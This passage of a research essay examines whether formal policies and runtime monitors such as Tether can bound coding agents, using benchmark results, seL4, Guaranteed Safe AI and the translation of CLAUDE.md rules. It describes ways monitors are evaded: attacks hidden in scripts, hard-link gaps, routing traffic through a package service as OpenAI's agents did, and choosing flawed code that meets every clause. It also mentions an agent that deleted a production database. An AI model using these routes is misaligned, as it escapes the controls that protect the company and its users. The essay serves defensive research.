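The 4.7% false alarm rate probably also makes Tether look better than it is, because the researchers adjusted its policy to the same benchmarks. The benchmarks came without a security policy, so they had a language model propose one, ran it on benchmark traces, and revised it until it kept its security guarantees without blocking too much benign work. They also used each task's description to set its labels and list of permitted hosts, but they didn't use any information about the harmful side tasks. A company writing a policy for its own repository should expect a higher rate at first.

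For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews the agent's proposed actions, on the same runs. They tested it first with its default rules, then with Tether's policy and task settings added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
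| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With its default rules, Auto Mode often blocked file edits that the task explicitly allowed. Giving it the policy reduced these false alarms, but it then sometimes allowed requests to hosts outside the permitted list. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup, and its verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next.

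The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy caught 143 of 145 attacks and wrongly blocked 1.7% of benign runs, compared with 5.0% for Tether. On MonitoringBenchHonest, it caught 82% of attacks and wrongly blocked 15% of benign runs, compared with 2.3% for Tether. The selection of runs also favored Tether, because it excluded the attacks that a monitor can recognize only by reading content, where a language model has the advantage.

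Even a low false alarm rate is a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, a monitor with Tether's measured rates would block that run along with about 47 harmless ones. Developers who see that many false alarms may start approving everything.

### Harm that leaves ordinary effects

Suppose the agent edits the reset page so that links expire after 60 minutes, and in another run makes the same edit without the expiry check. Tether describes both as a `write` to the same file, with the same labels. By the argument about α, no rule over these 11 actions can permit the first edit and forbid the second, and a policy that forbade both would prevent the agent from doing its job.

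The second edit is a *semantic violation*, a harmful act that breaks no rule about files, processes or network traffic. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require reading the content, and conclude that no formal runtime monitor can handle these runs.

Those percentages are easy to misread as shares of the whole benchmarks. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Küçükkurt and Elasky, 2026) gives the size of MonitoringBenchHonest as 1,100 runs, so the 417 in Tether's main evaluation are already 38% of it. Sistla and colleagues say that Tether could intercept another 36.3% by blocking all databases and background processes. If all of these were shares of the full benchmark, adding the 28.2% would bring the total to more than 100%. The 28.2% is most naturally read as a share of the replayable runs outside the main evaluation,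 in which case semantic cases make up at most about 18% of the full benchmark.

The conclusion about formal monitors is limited to monitors whose rules refer only to system effects. A check inside the finished application could refuse an expired link or a used one, but someone would have to write that check for this feature, and more checks for every other way the code could go wrong.

Sistla and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a trusted language model reads the content and reports additional abstract actions to the monitor. A rule could then refer to an action such as "weakens a login check". The guarantee would hold only if the model classified every edit correctly, and an attacker could try to mislead the model.

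Databases and background processes are a different kind of gap, because Tether could be extended to model them. For now it can only block them outright, and blocking them would stop an agent from testing the password reset against a real database.

### Why cautious tracking causes false alarms

System calls show which files a process opened, but not which bytes affected its output. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if the script ignored what it read. If Tether assumed that no data had moved, an attacker could pass a secret undetected through any program that Tether could not analyze. Overestimating data flow preserves the guarantee but causes false alarms.

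When `npm test` runs, the test process reads the settings file containing the mail key and later prints "all tests passed". Under Tether's rules, this counts as showing the mail key to the model, because a process that had read the key printed to the terminal. If the key is labelled Secret, the policy from the evaluation blocks the command. To run the tests, the company would have to give them a dummy key or relax the label.

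In the evaluation, only 17 of the 74 false alarms came from reads of this kind. A typical cause was `grep -r`, which opens every file in a folder, including secret ones, to search for text. Another 50 involved unrequested edits to protected system files, often during a package installation, and 7 involved hosts that nobody had declared for the task. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 as correct applications of the policy and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases instead of refusing. Overestimating data flow by itself therefore stopped about 1% of benign work in these runs.

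### How labels spread through a language model

Overestimation is much harder to avoid once data has passed through the model. When a program copies a file, its system calls show which files were involved. A model's response could depend on any part of its history, and there is no program text to inspect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions that the model received. The paper calls this approach sound but possibly "overly conservative".

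Tether does the same with *T*. Suppose the agent in the upload example prints the inventory to the terminal instead of copying it. *T* rises to Sensitive, and none of the 11 actions can lower it. The full version of the upload rule checks *T* as well as the file's label, so Tether blocks every later upload to GitHub, including the harmless status report. Each file the agent writes afterwards becomes at least Sensitive. If a second agent reads one of those files, that agent's history becomes Sensitive too.

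Researchers call this *label creep* or label explosion. Eventually nearly everything carries the strictest label, so the labels no longer help in deciding what to allow.

Dividing work among several agents slows the spread of high-sensitivity labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on randomly generated tasks and measured the share of tool calls that received a high-sensitivity label. The share fell when they used more agents, let agents pass data directly instead of through intermediaries, or gave all the sensitive tools to a few agents. Using more agents with direct links also created more connections to monitor, up to the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left many calls with the high-sensitivity label, and they concluded that some way of removing labels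 is necessary. The simulation contained no language model and assumed that labels are never removed, so it shows the consequences of that assumption but does not measure how often real agents get stuck.

One way to remove labels is to work out which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in more than 2,000 groups of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible influence on the output. Their tool examines *attention*, which transformers, the usual kind of language model, use to move information from one position in a text to another. They proved that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only along paths of attention.

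However, the model gives every input at least a little attention, and Xu and colleagues also proved that an input with very little attention can still decide the output, so no cutoff is certain to be safe. They use examples with known answers to choose a cutoff at which the tool misses, on average, at most a chosen fraction of the real influences. In a test on an agent under attack, the tool removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed an average of 3.9% of the real influences. A policy that used the remaining labels still stopped all 34 of the attackers' actions.

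This method gives a weaker guarantee than a bound, which covers every run. It controls only an average, and only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. An attacker has a strong incentive to write text that does not resemble them. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter approach, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone.

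Secrets can often stay out of the model's history, because the agent can move the settings file around without displaying it. Untrusted text is harder to keep out, because a coding agent can hardly work without reading it. Once the agent reads text labeled Untrusted, the policy in Tether's evaluation refuses any later request for administrator rights, which the agent may need to install a package. By default, that policy treats anything without an explicit label as Public and Trusted. This avoids such refusals, but a malicious web page then counts as trustworthy unless someone has labeled its source.

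Information-flow systems traditionally allow controlled exceptions. *Declassification* releases specified secret data, and *endorsement* treats chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a digital signature on a library's documentation could help justify an endorsement, but warns that a signature proves only where the text came from. Whoever grants the exception still has to judge from the text's meaning whether its instructions are safe to follow.

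## What a complete specification would have to contain

In the argument from comprehensibility, a specification is complete if it covers every harm the owner would object to. The company would also need the specification to still let the agent do its job.

### Three meanings of "complete"

People use "complete" for three different properties of a specification. A specification is *total* if every action gets a verdict, *protective* if it rules out every harm that matters, and *permissive* if every legitimate task remains possible.

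Making a specification total takes almost no effort. It only needs a default rule that denies whatever no other rule permits, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. The difficulty is making it protective and permissive at once. "Deny everything" is total and protects against anything the agent might do, but it leaves the company without a password reset. "Allow everything" is also total, and it is permissive, but it would have let the agent at PocketOS delete the database.

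The monitor's description of a run, α(*t*), gives a precise condition for this. Let *H* be the set of harmful runs. A specification can be both protective and permissive only if:

> for every legitimate task there is a run *t* that completes it, with α(*t*) ≠ α(*h*) for every *h* in *H*

If a legitimate edit and a harmful one have the same description, the specification has to forbid the legitimate edit or permit the harmful one. This happens with the password reset when descriptions cover only system effects, because the edit without the expiry check has the same description as the correct edit. A complete specification therefore needs rules about what the finished code does, even if some other mechanism has to check them.

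### Eight parts

A specification that met all three requirements would need at least the following parts.

| Part | Example for the password reset | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets and adversary | Protect customers' accounts from a stranger who can write issues and web pages but cannot log in to the company's machines | Nobody can tell whether a missing rule is a mistake or a deliberate omission |
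| Action vocabulary with exact meanings | Copying a file also copies its label | Two readers can disagree about whether a command breaks a rule |
| Initial labels | The settings file is Secret | The rule against sending secrets never applies, because nothing counts as secret |
| Frame conditions | Resetting one password changes no other account | Code can do what it should and something harmful as well |
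| Authority for exceptions | The head of security may allow one extra host for one session | Work stops at the first unforeseen need, or the agent can get approval from anyone |
| Assumptions | The kernel enforces file permissions, the compiler is correct, and the package registry delivers the package it lists | The guarantee depends on conditions that nobody has written down or checked |
| Requirements on the resulting code | A reset token works once | The agent obeys every rule and leaves a security flaw behind |
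| Rules for changing the specification | The agent cannot edit the policy file | The agent can remove a rule that is in its way |

The description of the adversary affects many other parts of the specification. An attacker who can only read the reset page can't tell which addresses are registered if the page shows the same text for all of them. If the attacker can also measure response times, the specification needs a rule about timing, because sending an email takes longer than sending none, and the delay may reveal that an address is registered.

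Assumptions about outside services can also hide a lot of risk. The company's email provider handles every reset link, so a dishonest employee there could take over any account. The company will probably decide to trust the provider, and writing this down as an assumption at least shows that someone made the decision.

### Frame conditions

Programmers often specify an operation by what must be true after it finishes. For a function that gives user *u* the new password *p*, this might be:

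```
reset(u, p):   password'(u) = p
```

The mark after `password` refers to its value after the operation. A correct function meets this specification, but so does one that gives every customer the password *p*, or one that also makes *u* an administrator. To rule these out, the specification needs a *frame condition*, which states what must stay unchanged.

Writing frame conditions one operation at a time is tedious. An application with 200 operations and 50 kinds of stored data has 10,000 pairs of the two, and most operations should leave most data alone. Each new kind of data would require up to 200 more statements. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, adapted a solution from artificial intelligence research called *explanation closure*. Instead of listing what each operation leaves alone, the author lists, for each kind of data,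 everything that could explain a change:

```
if password'(v) ≠ password(v), then the operation was
    a reset with a live token for v, or
    a password change by v while signed in
```

This takes 50 statements instead of thousands, and it works better when the author doesn't know about part of the application. In the example from the argument from comprehensibility, the application has a forgotten tool that lets support staff set passwords. An author who doesn't know about the tool will leave it out of the list. A checker that examines the whole application will then report that the tool breaks the rule, so the author learns about it without having to read all 400,000 lines.

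The method does not help with data the author forgets altogether. If the old mobile app signs people in with a stored key instead of a password, and no statement covers those keys, an operation can change them without breaking any rule. The author could reduce this risk by having a program list every table and column in the database and requiring a statement for each.

### Twelve clauses for the password reset

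Here is a first attempt at a specification for the task. The last column lists any key word that has no formal definition yet.

| | Clause | Undefined word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor denies any action that no clause permits | |
| 2 | The agent may read any file in the repository that holds no sensitive data | **sensitive** |
| 3 | The agent may change files only in the folders for login code, email templates, tests and database changes | |
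| 4 | The agent may install packages that are necessary for the task | **necessary** |
| 5 | The agent may connect only to the package registry and the company's repository | |
| 6 | The agent may push only to branches whose names begin with `agent/` | |
| 7 | The agent may not delete or weaken a test | **weaken** |
| 8 | A reset token changes the password of one account, once, within an hour of its creation | |
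| 9 | An account's password changes only at the request of someone authorised to change it | **authorised** |
| 10 | The reset page shows the same text whether or not an address has an account | |
| 11 | The head of security may approve an exception to clauses 3 to 6 if the risk is acceptable | **acceptable** |
| 12 | The agent may not change these clauses, the labels or the monitor | |

An undefined word keeps the specification from being total, despite clause 1. When the agent asks to install an email library, the monitor cannot determine whether clause 4 permits it, so it cannot determine whether the default applies.

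Replacing these words with exact ones requires decisions. For "sensitive", the company could list the files that hold secrets, but the list would miss a log file that started recording customers' addresses after the list was written. "Necessary" literally means that the agent could not do the task without the package. Almost no package meets that definition, because the agent could write its own code for sending email. The company would more likely use a list of approved packages, which is exact but doesn't test whether the task needs the package. "Authorised" could become the explanation-closure rule for passwords, once someone has decided whether the support tool belongs on that rule's list.

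The clauses without a marked word also depend on details. Clause 8 needs a trustworthy clock, and clause 10 covers the text of the page but not how long it takes to appear.

### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 microkernel shows what a finished specification of real software looks like. A microkernel is a very small operating system core, which here manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages between them. In Klein et al. (2014), the seL4 team describes a chain of four descriptions of the kernel:

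1. The *abstract specification* defines what each system call does.
2. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is what programmers would normally call the kernel.
4. The binary code is what the processor runs.

Each description *refines* the one before it, meaning that it allows only behavior that the earlier one allows. The proofs of the steps therefore combine into a proof that the binary does only what the abstract specification permits. In the proof linking the two specifications, 80% of the effort went into *invariants*, which are statements that hold in every state the system can reach.

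The sizes below, except the rough size of the specification, are from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The effort figures are from Klein et al.

| | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 are verified, and 600 lines of assembly | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | A few thousand lines | 4 person-months |
| Correctness proof down to the C code, completed in 2009 | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools |
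| Later proofs of security | | 4.1 person-years |

These numbers make specification look easier than it is. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable specification. Roughly half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof more convenient. The team was also specifying a small kernel it had designed itself, which it understood better than anyone at the company understands the company's web application.

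At about 27 lines of proof per line of code, the 400,000-line application would need more than ten million lines of proof. Software that writes proofs can greatly reduce this work. It helps less with the specification, which for seL4 is a sizable fraction of the code's length. At one line of specification for every three of code, the application would need more than 130,000 lines of specification, and someone would have to judge whether they were right.

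The seL4 proof models the programs that run on the kernel as able to make any change to the memory they can access, so it covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs alike. A specification for a coding agent can treat the language model in the same way, without a theory of the model's goals.

The other result concerns confidentiality, which took 40.7 person-months, compared with a total of 7.4 for integrity, the guarantee that programs cannot change data without permission. Once the team had proved integrity for the abstract specification, refinement carried it down to the code, because removing behaviors cannot break it. Removing behaviors can create a leak, however, as in Clarkson and Schneider's program that hides a secret among random outputs. The team therefore had to remove from the specification any open choices that programs could observe.

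These guarantees depend on a correct setup. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the integrity theorem does not hold if someone gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. This is the same problem as wrong initial labels. The proofs also depend on a list of assumptions in seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The assembly code is correct, and so is the code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines.
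- The hardware works as its model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The foundation knows this to be false, because the proof does not cover timing.

The compiler is absent from this list for kernel versions with a proof about the binary. Elsewhere it remains an assumption.

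The kernel's record since 2009 fits this division closely. The foundation reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, people found small defects in every unverified category, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The foundation still tests the verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

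A company that ran its agent on seL4 would have a much more reliable trusted computing base for clauses 3 and 5. seL4 would not help with clause 8, because the kernel's specification does not cover reset tokens.

### Where verified systems still fail

More evidence about gaps in specifications comes from distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate to provide one service. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs.

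| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The *shim layer*, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide a second command inside a request by including a line break |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool overlooked crashes of IronFleet's prover, so it reported that incorrect programs had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |

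The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols the machines use to coordinate, which were the main target of the proofs. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Verification therefore seems to have worked where people applied it. All 16 bugs the researchers found in the verified systems came from mistaken assumptions, most of them about the code around the proof. Three prototypes are a small sample, though, and the researchers concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating system or the core of the verifier.

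The IronFleet case closely resembles clause 8. A network can deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet's code correctly ignored the duplicate. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution, but an application built on IronFleet might well depend on it. If a company's specification omitted the word "once" from clause 8, an agent could remove the check for used tokens and the proof would still succeed.

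Fonseca and colleagues turned their experiment into a general test. A tool randomly disables parts of the code, then runs the verifier again. If the damaged code passes, the specification probably has a gap. In three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find the gap the researchers already knew about.

This test does not require anyone to understand the whole codebase, so it partly answers premise 3 of the argument from comprehensibility. But it can only reveal missing requirements that the code already meets. If the reset page never limited how many tokens a stranger could guess, and no clause requires such a limit, there is no limit to disable, so the test cannot reveal that the requirement is missing.

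More recent work also finds problems at the limits of what proofs cover. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes an urgent need to clarify how the kernel's proofs handle timing and where they connect to the programs that run on the kernel. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in programs based on Raft, a coordination protocol with a formal specification. This is weaker evidence, because Antithesis sells software testing, and specifying a protocol doesn't prove that the programs implementing it are correct.

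### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for formal specifications covers AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
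- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

With the world model, the specification can include rules about consequences, such as "the agent never publishes code", as well as rules about the text the agent outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, such as clauses 5 and 6. A complete specification for the password reset would belong at level 6, where handwritten rules cover comprehensive properties. For software, they suggest a specification could try to cover both the intended functions and the absence of vulnerabilities.

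They recognize the problem of undefined words, noting that "harm" is vague because people disagree about borderline cases. At level 4, the rules are in formal logic, but trained neural networks determine whether some of the concepts apply. A network could classify a file as "sensitive" or not. Clause 2 would then always give a verdict, but the guarantee would depend on the network classifying the file correctly.

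Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of 200 tool calls would meet its specification with probability at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Raising this bound to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 20,000.

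For coding agents, ε is hard to estimate because an attacker will look for the steps where the model is wrong. Hard links left a gap in Tether's early version that ordinary work might rarely have exposed, but an agent trying to evade the monitor could have used it every time.

### The dispute over feasibility

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson adds that the most serious threats from AI involve people and other living things, which nobody can model accurately or measure in enough detail.

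This objection is weaker for a coding agent, because its immediate surroundings are files, processes and programs, and engineers have already defined most of these exactly. The objection still applies to the support employee who receives a convincing phone call and to the engineer who decides whether to approve an exception.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the programmer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, offers a criticism that applies more directly to software. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used testing library and supports formal verification as one method among several. The talk describes difficult gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. On this view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone must show that the model matches reality.

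Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that the model does not have to be precise as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A runtime monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup system when they disagree. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids, and considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

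In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and rejected the claim that "non-vacuous" sound overapproximations are feasible. A model in which any action might have any effect is sound but vacuous, because a verifier using it could not approve any action. The two sides are therefore arguing about whether a protective specification for a complicated domain can also be permissive.

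Whether a specification can be both sound and non-vacuous seems to depend on the domain. The seL4 proof is sound and far from vacuous, but it covers a small kernel. Tether overestimates data flow and still lets most benign runs finish, but only because it ignores what the code means. A coding agent also takes its instructions in natural language, the domain Ammann would exclude.

Ammann's post also shows how much freedom a specification can leave an untrusted system. If the verifier accepts only an answer that is provably the unique correct one, the AI can influence the world by at most one bit, because its only choice is whether to answer. If *N* different answers are acceptable, its choice can carry up to log₂(*N* + 1) bits. A huge number of programs would satisfy all 12 clauses, even with every word defined, and a misaligned agent could choose one with a flaw that no clause mentions.

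Steve Omohundro, another co-author, commented on the same post that critics had misread one of the best-known examples, a machine that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else, so the machine would not have to predict which sequences are harmful. The list of approved packages for clause 4 works the same way. It makes the formal part easy, but how well it protects then depends on the people who maintain the list.

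Safeguarded AI, the programme most closely connected with the proposal, has since moved towards software. It is funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple was working when the paper appeared. One part of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for AI systems with guarantees, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists it as cancelled in a change of strategy. In an interview about the change, ARIA (2025) described a broader set of tools that would also cover software and hardware verification. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says these tools should let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, ARIA asked which security-critical systems people could now verify.

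This direction suits coding agents better than the original one, because the definitions of programming languages and operating systems already provide much of the world model for a program. Faster proofs would help the company show that its reset page satisfies clause 8, but nobody can begin a proof for clause 9 until someone decides who is authorised to change a password.

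## Turning developers' intentions into formal rules

Developers have already written down much of what they want from coding agents, but nearly all of it is prose in files such as CLAUDE.md. If software could turn that prose into rules for a monitor, a company would not have to write its policy from scratch. Whether this would work depends on how much of the prose states something a machine could check, and on whether anyone can tell that the rules preserve its meaning.

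### Security rules in CLAUDE.md files

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of the security rules in these files Claude Code could already enforce. The study used files from 481 public repositories and had four steps:

1. A program split each file into lines or sentences and kept those with words such as "must", "never" or "do not". This produced 4,661 candidates.
2. A language model judged whether breaking each candidate could cause a security or privacy harm, and marked 870 as security rules.
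3. The model also judged whether Claude Code documents a built-in control, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting, that covers the whole rule without extra code.
4. Two security practitioners judged a sample of 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

The result depends on how closely a control has to match the rule.

| Who judged, and how strictly | Rules with a matching control |
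|---|---|
| The language model, on all 870 rules | 16.6% |
| One practitioner, accepting partial matches | 14.3% |
| Both practitioners after settling their disagreements, complete matches only | 4.4% |

Before resolving their disagreements, the practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security rules, so the spread in the figures comes mostly from how a match is defined. The lowest figure is the most relevant to a bound, because a control that covers half of a rule leaves the rest to the agent's judgment.

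A permission rule can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a package to the public. The built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they check commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. A company could add a scanner that searches for strings in the format of known keys, but it would miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

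A slight change in an instruction's wording can leave it without a matching control. For "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a permission rule can block the command or prompt the user every time, but it cannot detect whether a release is under way. A script could also get around a plain ban on npm publish. Yan counted whether a control exists, not whether it holds at runtime, so 4.4% is not the share of rules that effectively bound an agent.

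The sample has limits too. GitHub's search returned at most 1,000 files, ranked by relevance, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, the site's measure of popularity. A practitioner read 50 files in full and found 95 security rules, but the keyword search had caught only 63 of them (66.3%). The language model's estimate was 25.1% on a second collection of files, compared with 16.6% on the first, and no human checked the second estimate.

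More importantly, a rule without a built-in control may still be enforceable. Developers can attach their own programs, called hooks, which run before the agent acts, and Yan did not count these. The rules that Zheng and colleagues collected indicate what information hooks would need. Of the 83% that a monitor could in principle check from system activity and file contents, only 26.4% name every command and path they depend on. Another 64.2% need facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% need facts about the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. So only about 22% of all the rules are both checkable and complete as written.

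Prose can also contain unnoticed conflicts. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file. It told them to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request and which the tasks did not ask for. Three agents followed the task, while Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The size of the drop means little, because each agent ran only once per task and passing the tests required following the task. But a translator turning the file into formal rules would have to choose which instruction takes priority, and the file does not settle that.

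### Narrow agents and general ones

Researchers have rarely written exact rules for agents either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety or security and found that 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify. In 61% of the benchmarks, the agent received no safety requirements at all and had to rely on common sense. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe".

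Only five benchmarks had verifiable rules covering everything the agent does, and all five were for domain-specific agents, which do a fixed range of tasks with a few specialized tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. Because benchmarks reflect what interests researchers, this is better evidence that researchers have neglected such rules for general-purpose agents than that the rules are impossible to write.

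Hong and colleagues also tried to recover the unstated rules from benchmarks' expected answers. In a benchmark about customer records, the expected response to one task was to refuse a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, but the expected response to another was to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both.

The researchers then examined three domain-specific settings to see which requirements a *symbolic guardrail* could enforce. A symbolic guardrail is ordinary program code that checks or restricts the agent's actions.

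| Setting | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. Before the airline agent cancels a ticket, for example, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer. Code could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up information, or matters of judgment, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

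When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents running GPT-4o or GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the setting. The guardrails prevented these violations by construction, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals with explanations helped the agents find permitted ways to finish. The medical figures are weaker evidence about real requirements, because a language model wrote the medical policy after the researchers asked it for verifiable rules.

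This success may not carry over to coding agents. Hong and colleagues class Claude Code as general-purpose because its tools are broad. The airline rule is easy to enforce because the tools already include the airline's concepts. `cancel_ticket` does one thing, and its arguments identify the ticket and the customer. But no argument of a coding agent's shell or editing tool indicates whether an edit removes the expiry check from reset links, so a simple check of the arguments can't detect the removal.

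A company can limit what some of the agent's tools can do. If the agent at PocketOS could have reached the production database only through a tool with no delete operation, it could not have wiped the data. The same approach suits tools for publishing packages and deploying the application. It doesn't suit the agent's main job, writing software, because that requires the ability to write almost any code.

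### When a formal policy means the same as the prose

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would have to achieve. Because the paper treats the model as untrusted, it calls for a process that turns the natural-language source, *N*, into a formal policy, *P*, for a monitor outside the model to enforce. The proposed criterion is *mutual entailment*, meaning that *N* and *P* agree about what to authorize in every state the system can reach:

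> for every reachable state *s* and action *a*: *P* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *N* permits *a* in *s*

If *P* permits something that *N* forbids, the agent can do harm that the author meant to exclude, and if *P* forbids something that *N* permits, the agent cannot do legitimate work. This criterion resembles the requirement that a complete specification be both protective and permissive. But it compares *P* with a text instead of with everything the owner would object to, so even a perfect translation would leave out whatever the author forgot to write.

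Nobody can check the criterion directly, because *N* may be ambiguous and then has no definite answer for some actions. The paper therefore divides the task into three open problems:

- *Grounding* is fixing what the words in *N* refer to. For "never commit secrets", someone must decide which files and strings count as secrets.
- *Checkability* is finding a reliable way to compare *P* with *N*. Any automatic judge of ordinary language will sometimes be wrong, so the question is whether restricting the form of *N* or *P* makes errors rare enough.
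- *Synthesis* is producing *P* by a method that limits how far it can differ from *N*, and that can revise *P* when the instructions change.

Grounding can fail even when every word seems clear. Clause 5 of the password-reset specification lets the agent connect only to the package registry and the company's repository. In the incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached arbitrary internet addresses by having a shared package service make the requests for them. An agent that did this through the company's registry would obey clause 5 but defeat its purpose, because whoever wrote the clause was thinking of the registry as a source of packages, not as a server that could forward requests elsewhere.

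*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames the incident on incomplete mediation and excessive privilege, and rejects the conclusion that no outside system can contain a capable agent. That seems right, but to close the route, someone would still have needed to know what the package service could do. According to the argument from comprehensibility, this kind of knowledge is missing.

### Automatic translation into policy code

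Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns a project's instruction file into executable checks:

1. It splits the file while keeping track of headings, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a statement that makes sense on its own.
3. The model sorts the statements according to whether they concern commands, source code or the structure of the project.
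4. A coding agent writes a Python check for each statement, and the tool confirms that the check runs.

The tool interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, given the instruction "Use pnpm" (a program for installing packages), it blocks three other such programs everywhere in the project. It sends instructions that need judgment to a language model, which can only issue warnings.

The tool produced 788 checks for 12 repositories. People reviewed 384 of the violations the checks flagged and found that 82.8% were real. Agents that received feedback from the checks ended with no violations on 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% for agents that had only read the instructions. However, Sharma used the generated checks to measure compliance, so this comparison shows that agents respond to the checks, not that the checks capture what the instructions mean. The 82.8% figure also doesn't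 measure how many violations the checks missed. Sharma designed the tool for well-meaning agents that make mistakes and does not claim that it would stop an attacker.

A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), calls translation a bottleneck because models usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. On one benchmark it cites, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Up to 96.1% of the output was valid, but GPT-4o captured the intended problem only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model 34.2%. Newer models probably do much better. The survey also says that nobody yet has a method for proving that such a translation is correct, whichever model produces it.

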